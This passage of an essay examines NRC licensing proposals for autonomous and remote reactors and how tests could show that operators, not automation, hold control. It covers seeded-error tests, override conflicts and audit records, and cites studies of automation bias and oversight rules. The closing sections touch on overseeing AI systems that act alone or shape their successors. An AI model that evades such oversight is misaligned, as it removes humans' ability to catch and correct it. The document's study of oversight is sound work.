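| Existing plant, Part 55 | Individually, from the NRC | Operating test every year, written examination every two years | Yes |
| Part 53, people may have to act | Individually, from the NRC | Complete examination at least every 24 months | Yes |
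| Part 53, nobody has to act | Automatically, with the job | At an interval the licensee proposes and the NRC approves | Yes |
| Part 57 proposal, people have to act | Individually, from the NRC | Every two years, by methods the licensee proposes | Yes |
| Part 57 proposal, nobody has to act | Automatically, with the job | By methods the licensee proposes, with no separate yearly operating test | No, but the NRC inspects it |

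The test for an operator-independent plant is also simpler than the five conditions in Part 53. The plant qualifies if it can stay within the 1-rem limit without any operator action. As NRC describes the class, the applicant doesn't have to show that an operator's mistake couldn't cause a larger release. That question arises elsewhere in the proposal, in deciding whether a plant may design its own programme of drug testing and fatigue limits. It would make sense to ask it about operator examinations too.

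According to the proposal, operators would have little to do, and "very long periods may elapse" before anyone needs to move the controls by hand. The general licence would stay in force throughout. Generally licensed operators wouldn't need a medical examination. No plant would have to own a full replica of its control room, and some could use the reactor itself for training and tests. An operator could practise a normal shutdown on the reactor, but a plant wouldn't deliberately damage it to test whether the operator detects a fault.

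The proposal still gives these operators considerable power in an emergency. The plant must provide a way to shut the reactor down immediately by hand, and a generally licensed operator could authorise a departure from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public. The NRC's reason is that it "cannot predict every possible scenario". This is a good reason, but it also means that operators will use this authority only in situations the safety analysis didn't foresee, which are the ones they have practised least.

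Comments on the proposal closed on 15 June. The executive order behind it called for a final rule by 23 November 2026, but gHale's article from late October implies that Part 57 was still a proposal then.

### Operating a reactor from somewhere else

Part 57 would also allow remote and autonomous operation, which the NRC expects to be a "paradigm shift" for itself and the industry. The agency asked the public whether to allow them and what extra requirements they would need.

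In remote operation, people control the reactor from outside the site, while in autonomous operation the system does its job and copes with failures without them. A reactor could combine the two, for example by running itself while someone far away watches and can shut it down. Some sites might have no staff, and the proposal already includes a rule for how often such sites must check that none of their more highly enriched fuel is missing. The proposal would also allow a reactor to change its power automatically in response to outside signals such as electricity demand, which existing rules forbid, provided that automatic protection or a qualified person keeps this safe.

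*Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, a paper from the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory by Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, considers how distance might affect operators. It discusses hypothetical arrangements, so it raises concerns to investigate and doesn't report experimental results. A remote operator can't hear a pump or smell smoke, and depends on cameras and sensors. When instruments failed at Fukushima Unit 1, operators had colleagues who could go outside and look for steam. If a reactor had no staff on site, it might be hours before anyone could check.

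Where a site keeps its own control room as a backup, the people there and the remote operators must agree on who is in charge. Small differences between their displays, such as what a colour means, could mislead the person taking over about the state of the plant. Operators who run several reactors could also mistake one for another. In research the paper cites on remote air traffic control and on ships, people found it hard to manage several places at once.

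Part 57 could let a single licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors, according to Power Magazine. Suppose one person watches 20 reactors, and each needs attention 1 percent of the time. If these periods are unrelated, two or more will need attention at once about 1.7 percent of the time, or 148 hours a year. But the periods may well be related, because identical reactors could share a software fault and a network failure could cut off all of them together.

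Testing such an operator on one simulated reactor would leave out much of the job. A realistic scenario might start with a minor alarm at one site, add a more serious fault at another, and then interrupt the data from both. It should also include a handover to any local staff. A plant that used its own reactor as the simulator couldn't stage any of this safely.

Surprise tests might also be harder to run. The NRC warns that workers at a small plant may be able to predict a random drug test, and it would require some plants to join a larger testing pool. Three operators who cover for one another could similarly work out when one of them was due for an unannounced drill. Companies that run similar reactors could pool their examiners, which would also give operators an evaluator who wasn't a close colleague.

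### Is it better to remove the task or test the person?

Designers have a strong argument for removing the need for human action. More training might have helped the Halden crews that started emergency cooling too late, but a reactor that cools itself doesn't rely on its crew to start cooling in time.

Engineers can also test a passive reactor directly. On 3 April 1986, at Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho, they disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. As the reactor heated up, its materials expanded and the chain reaction died away without anyone intervening. Later that day they cut off the normal route for removing heat, with the same result. No one has ever tested a crew on a real accident in this way. But two carefully prepared tests of one small reactor don't establish that every design sold as passive will behave as well after 20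 years of wear.

Giving every site the staff and examinations of a large plant would also be very expensive, as the NRC's economic analysis assumes 2,235 applicants under Part 57 over 40 years. If the reactors really can't do much harm, spending the money elsewhere would probably save more lives.

The objection to lighter testing is that it removes the evidence that anyone could intervene. If the safety analysis contains no necessary human actions, evaluators have no critical tasks to grade. An operator could pass every examination for ten years without showing whether they would recognise when a reactor wasn't behaving as its designers expected.

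How much this matters depends on how far one trusts the safety analysis and how bad an accident could be if the analysis were wrong. Under Part 57, the reactor's small fuel inventory limits the damage somewhat, even if the designers have overlooked something. Part 53 has no such limit on fuel and also covers large, complex reactors. The objection is therefore stronger under Part 53, where a large plant that qualified as self-reliant could use the lighter scheme for its operators despite having much more radioactivity to release.

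The Breakthrough Institute accepts lighter rules for plants that don't need operators to act, but warns that remote and autonomous operation may create new kinds of failure while removing some human errors. It wants the NRC to explain how a plant would show, throughout its life, that it still doesn't need operators to act, and what would replace full-time resident inspectors at sites without them.

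A licensee could partly answer the objection by writing scenarios in which a passive feature fails, even though such a failure is classed as not credible in the safety analysis. The operator would have to notice the failure, work out what was still functioning and decide whether to do anything. But operators who practise intervening may become too quick to interfere when the plant's safety systems are working, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. Some scenarios should therefore require the operator to leave the plant alone.

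## Could a test show that people, and not automation, hold control?

An operator who does not intervene because the safety systems are working looks much like one who has stopped paying attention. Even when an operator does intervene, evaluators can see the action but not what led to it.

Suppose a plant installs a computer system that reads the instruments during an accident and recommends the next step. In the burst-tube scenario from the operating test, it recommends isolating steam generator B. This is correct, the crew isolates B in time, and the evaluators pass it. The crew might still not control the plant, for any of these reasons:

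- Its members can diagnose a burst tube themselves, but on ordinary shifts they leave such work to the system.
- They isolated B because the system recommended it, and would have isolated A if it had recommended A.
- An automatic controller can also move the isolation valves. It agreed with the crew this time, but its command would have prevailed if it hadn't.

Existing nuclear tests mainly show that people can act. The operating test includes some conflicts with automation, such as the pressure controller acting on a false reading in the same scenario. But the crew expects a fault, and the scenario assumes that switching the controller to manual will work.

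Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person must meet four conditions to oversee a system effectively. The person must be able to change what the system does or what results from it (causal power), and must know enough to see when and how to step in (epistemic access). The person must also have the self-control to decide on an action and carry it out, which is hard for someone exhausted or bored, and must want to reduce the risk.

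Competence makes some of the conditions easier to meet, but it isn't one of them. A highly competent operator whose switch doesn't work has no causal power. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

### Turning the aids off

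The simplest test would be to run the burst-tube scenario without the recommendation system, so that the crew would have to work out from the instruments and procedures which steam generator was leaking. A crew that succeeds still has the knowledge it would need to disagree with the system's recommendations, so this test would detect the loss of skill that automation can cause.

A crew that fails probably can't check the system's advice properly either. There are exceptions, because recognising a wrong answer is often easier than finding the right one. An operator might take too long to diagnose the leak alone but see at once that the system had picked a steam generator with a steady water level.

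The test doesn't show what people do when the system is on. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent correctly when it was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

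If the radiologists had rated the cases by their own judgement, the AI's suggestions would have made much less difference. The experiment probably exaggerates how often this causes harm in practice, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But a test with the AI turned off would not have shown this effect.

This test would add little work at a plant with a full simulator. Evaluators could turn the aid off in one of the scenarios they already run, after deciding how much extra time to allow. The test would be riskier at a plant that trains its operators on the reactor itself, where turning off an aid could remove a layer of protection.

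### Planting wrong recommendations

In a seeded-error test, the automated system stays on, but training staff make some of its recommendations wrong. The operators know that the system can be wrong, but not when. Evaluators then measure the share of wrong recommendations each operator rejects (the hit rate) and the share of sound ones each operator rejects (the false-alarm rate).

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend analysing this kind of task with signal detection theory. Psychologists use the theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. The measure of the first, called sensitivity or *d′*, is

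*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A proportion of 50 percent gives 0, 75 percent gives about 0.67 and 5 percent gives about −1.64.

Suppose two operators each see 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Careful operator | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 15 of 20 (75%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
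| Sound recommendations rejected | 9 of 180 (5%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Recommendations approved | 176 of 200 (88%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Correct decisions | 186 of 200 (93%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| *d′* | 0.67 + 1.64 = 2.3 | −1.64 + 1.64 = 0 |

Both operators approve most recommendations, so a supervisor looking at approval rates might not notice much difference. But the second operator's rejections are unrelated to whether the recommendation is wrong.

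The share of correct decisions isn't a good measure either. Someone who approved all 200 recommendations without reading them would be right 90 percent of the time, a higher score than the rubber stamp's. If only 2 percent of recommendations were wrong, that person would be right 98 percent of the time and the careful operator only about 95 percent. Simple accuracy doesn't separate the ability to tell things apart from the willingness to give a particular answer, according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science.

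Evaluators should look at both how often a crew rejects errors and how often it rejects sound recommendations, because a high *d′* isn't enough on its own. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, explains its measures with the example of an overseer that rejects 99 percent of errors and 58 percent of sound recommendations. The overseer's *d′* is about 2.1, close to the careful operator's, but a crew that rejected more than half of all good advice would be better off without the system.

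The same study counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects an error and also names what is wrong with it. A control-room test could easily do the same. An operator who rejects the advice to isolate A because the water level is rising in B has clearly checked it, but one who "had a bad feeling" may just have been lucky.

### What planted errors have shown about people

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience took a test like this. They scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them about the alterations.

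The participants caught 44 percent of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the sound scores, a *d′* of about 1.1. They clearly did not just approve whatever the AI gave them, but they missed more than half of the planted errors, even though these were fairly large and the researchers had chosen them because people could verify them from the video. Participants also often noticed an error without changing their own score, which may have been right because they had settled on that score before seeing the AI's. A test therefore has to record both what people notice and what they do.

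Recording people's own answers first also makes it easier to tell whose judgement prevailed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates *d′* only from cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, because when the two agree, there is no way to tell who would have given way. Answering first may also protect people from bad advice. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case first partly reduced the influence of the machine's answer, although people liked the system less.

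*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design with cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public. Participants switched from their own answer to the machine's wrong one, which the study counts as automation bias, at a rate of 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. The study didn't cover the opposite error, in which people miss a problem because the machine hasn't pointed it out. A nuclear test would need to cover both errors. For example, the system might recommend isolating the wrong steam generator in one scenario and fail to mention a stuck relief valve in another.

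The test should also make rejecting advice as much trouble as it is in real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An operator who has to write a report after every override may let a doubtful recommendation pass on a busy night, then reject the same one in a test that requires no report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one condition for real oversight that overriding the machine shouldn't harm a person's career.

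How advice is presented to operators can matter too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people weigh hypotheses. With the second kind, people needed about as much evidence before deciding as they did without AI. The amount of evidence people needed could differ between the two designs even when overall performance was the same, so a plant that redesigned the screen would need to test its operators again.

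### The cost of planting errors

Seeded errors are hard to write because they have to be plausible enough that nobody catches them at a glance, but clearly wrong to someone who checks. Dong and colleagues planted 34 errors and had to discard eight as invalid.

The test also needs a fair number of errors for the operator to catch. If an operator catches 15 of 20, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 51 to 91 percent. For an operator who approves almost everything and catches only one of 20, it runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent. Twenty errors are enough to tell these two operators apart, but distinguishing a 75 percent hit rate from a 60 percent one would take around 150 errors for each operator.

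An accident scenario may have room for only one or two planted errors, so a crew would need 10 to 20 scenarios to face 20 errors, and the yearly operating test has two scenarios. Plants could instead insert the errors into ordinary training sessions and build up a record for each crew over a couple of years. Alternatively, they could pool the results of all crews, which would show whether the plant had a problem but not which operators did.

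Staff would have to run the test on a simulator, because nobody should give wrong advice to the crew of a working reactor. They would also have to tell the crew afterwards which recommendations they had altered, or the crew might learn to distrust a system that is usually right.

Errors are also much more common in the test than they would be in real work. Suppose the system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations. Over 10,000 recommendations, the careful operator would reject seven or eight of the ten wrong ones, along with about 500 correct ones. Managers would probably complain about the 500, and the operator might start approving more. A good result therefore shows that an operator can catch errors when looking for them, but not that the operator would keep looking in real work.

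### Making the commands conflict

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Their examples include a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default.

Engineers could test whether people hold control by having the operator and the automation give conflicting commands. In the block-valve example from the beginning, they would then check the position of the valve itself. They shouldn't rely on a light that shows only which signal was sent, as the one at Three Mile Island did.

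They would have to do at least some of this on the real equipment, probably while the reactor was shut down for refuelling. An override could behave differently in the plant than in the simulator, as the cooling valve at Robinson did.

The main difficulty is the number of possible conflicts. If operators and automation can both command 40 pieces of equipment, from two control stations and in three operating modes, there are 240 combinations. Testing each for ten minutes would take 40 hours, which is feasible. But the result might also depend on whether a sensor has failed, a network is slow or another controller is active. With ten such conditions, each present or absent, testing all 245,760 combinations would take nearly five years without a break.

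A successful override doesn't show that the operator would know when to use it. Human commands also shouldn't always prevail, as the override of the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island showed. The test should therefore compare the result with what the designers intended for each function. For a reactor trip, human control might mean that a person can always start the trip but can't easily cancel it.

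The arms-control researchers Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose a similar compromise for weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They want a human decision behind each use of force, but would exempt systems that shoot down incoming missiles too quickly for a person to respond. These systems would still need human supervision, and would have to wait for a person to decide whenever there was time.

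### Watching ordinary work and checking the records

None of these tests shows how the plant runs on an ordinary day. To find out, an inspector would have to arrive unannounced, watch the crew, and compare what it did with the plant's records of who or what sent each command. If the records show that automation made 400 adjustments in a week and the operators made three, the operators' skill at making them by hand has little effect on how the plant runs.

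Records could also show whether operators check the automation's recommendations. An operator who approves each one in four seconds, when reading it takes 20, isn't checking them. A slower approval is harder to interpret, since the operator may have been reading carefully or doing something else, but an inspector in the room could tell which.

A lack of overrides shows very little. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator sees 300 in a month, there is about a 74 percent chance that none was wrong, in which case even a vigilant operator would have had no reason to reject any. A plant would therefore still need seeded errors, even with perfect records.

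Gubrud and Altmann have worked out how to make such records trustworthy enough for an arms-control treaty. They would verify after an attack that a person had ordered it, rather than inspect the weapon's software. They think it "virtually impossible" to verify that the software contains no option to fire by itself, and expect states to refuse such an intrusive inspection anyway.

The operator's console would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the command, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A sealed device, called a "glass box" because everyone would know how it worked, would compute a short code from this record and store it with the time. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code. The state would keep the record and give inspectors only the codes, so it wouldn't have to reveal military secrets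 unless someone had good reason to question an attack. A second box on the weapon would record when it fired. If the weapon fired before the operator's command, the command can't have been the cause.

Altmann still supported this approach 11 years later, in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). A nuclear plant could use a simpler version for a short list of critical actions. Many plants already record when a valve moves, but to prove that a person was in control, they would also have to record where the command came from and what the operator's screen showed just before it. Modifying plant computers to do this would be slow and expensive, and operators may object to being filmed all day.

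Such records can show that a person gave a command, but not that the person understood it. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argue that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target isn't human control in any substantial sense if the person isn't really aware of the situation. Gubrud and Altmann would require a commander to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if that isn't possible. A reactor crew has no such safe default, because doing nothing during an accident can also be disastrous.

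Inspectors would also have to decide what good oversight looks like. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that people asked to oversee an AI grading system tended to redo the grading themselves. They were using their own judgement, but an operator who did this with every recommendation would soon fall behind.

The largest demand would be on inspectors' time. The NRC has just stopped requiring separate observations in the control room, so it would have to reverse part of that decision. Even if a visit is unannounced, staff will know an inspector is there once the inspector walks in.

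### Could tests ever be enough?

Critics of human oversight doubt that people can do the job at all. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that the vast majority of evidence is against such policies. Green argues that people fail to catch algorithms' errors, and that requiring a person to be involved gives everyone a false sense of security while letting vendors and officials avoid blame.

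The evidence looks better for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work. When studies did find bias among experts doing their real work, there was much less of it. Thirteen studies aren't many, and the radiologists show that experts can also be badly misled. But licensed operators, who know their plant well and could lose their jobs over a mistake, are more like the experts than like the online workers.

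Green's argument is also a reason to test people. If oversight often fails, a regulator needs to know where, and Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them. Only a test can provide that evidence, because a control room's design can't show whether a tired operator will notice a wrong recommendation. The four tests also cover some of one another's gaps. It would be hard to argue that a crew merely approved the automation's recommendations if it could diagnose the accident unaided, caught most planted errors for the right reasons, prevailed in staged conflicts and behaved the same way on ordinary shifts.

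The case for relying on design instead starts with the third way a crew might lack control, which is that an automatic command overrides the crew's. A test shows only that the operator's command prevailed on the occasions tested. The wiring and software determine what happens on all other occasions, and the most important of these may involve rare combinations of failures that nobody thought to stage. A software update could also make last year's results irrelevant.

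Design also determines what the operator can know. If the system that makes recommendations also delivers every reading, a fault could corrupt both, and the operator would have nothing to check the advice against. The stuck gauges at Halden caused similar trouble, even though no machine was advising the crews. An inspector with the plant's drawings can find out whether the operator has independent instruments and whether the manual switch still works when the computer has crashed, while several hundred tests might not settle either question.

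This argument is convincing for simple equipment. If a switch physically disconnects the controller from the valve, an engineer can trace the circuit and confirm it with a few tests. The argument is much weaker for complicated software, as Gubrud and Altmann's pessimism about inspecting weapons suggests, and weaker still for AI systems whose behaviour even their developers can't fully predict from the code. Neither inspection nor testing gives much assurance that the human command will always prevail in such systems. It is better to give the operator a simple way to take over that doesn't depend on the software, and then inspect that.

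Inspecting the design is a better way than testing to find out whether the operator's command or the automation's would prevail. But even a perfect override switch is useless if nobody realises when to use it, so tests are needed to find out whether the operator's judgement is sound.

### Who might ask for proof

A European Union law could require evidence like this. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. High-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, which could cover some systems in European nuclear plants. The law does not apply to American plants.

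Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. An override test would apply directly to the last two requirements. The requirement about automation bias is odder, because people can know that they tend to trust machines and still do so. A seeded-error test would measure the tendency itself.

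The article sets no pass mark for any of this. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might ask whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. It is cheap but has the same weakness as a staffing count. An experiment would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they caught its errors. It would require specialists, and the results might not apply to another workplace.

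The three researchers suggest experiments where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They also point out that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests, though it might be necessary after every software update or change of staff. People's reliance on a system can change even when the system doesn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits. A test in the first month could therefore give a very different result from one in the third year.

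*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 14 to verification methods, including assessing whether operators can supervise the system and step in when necessary. But Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without agreed standards, companies could present almost any arrangement as compliant. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

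The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, gave companies more time than they expected to prepare for the duties on high-risk systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gave these as the latest possible dates. Standards bodies could use the delay to decide what counts as adequate human oversight. EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, has warned that just including a human in a decision is unlikely to prevent harmful results.

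Britain may ask for something broader. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Two of its four principles are that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in" and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. The government's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

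A seeded-error test measures whether people can tell when a system is going wrong, and an override test measures whether they step in, so the nuclear methods would be a reasonable place to start. But Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, and the methods may not work there. Evaluators have to know the right answer to plant an error. They know which steam generator has the burst tube because they chose it, but they may not know whether a change an advanced AI system proposes for its successor is safe.

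Such a system may also act without first giving a person a recommendation to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight all assume a machine that gives its output to a human. Someone who monitors a system that acts by itself needs a way to tell a bad action from a merely unusual one, and a test of that person would need one too.
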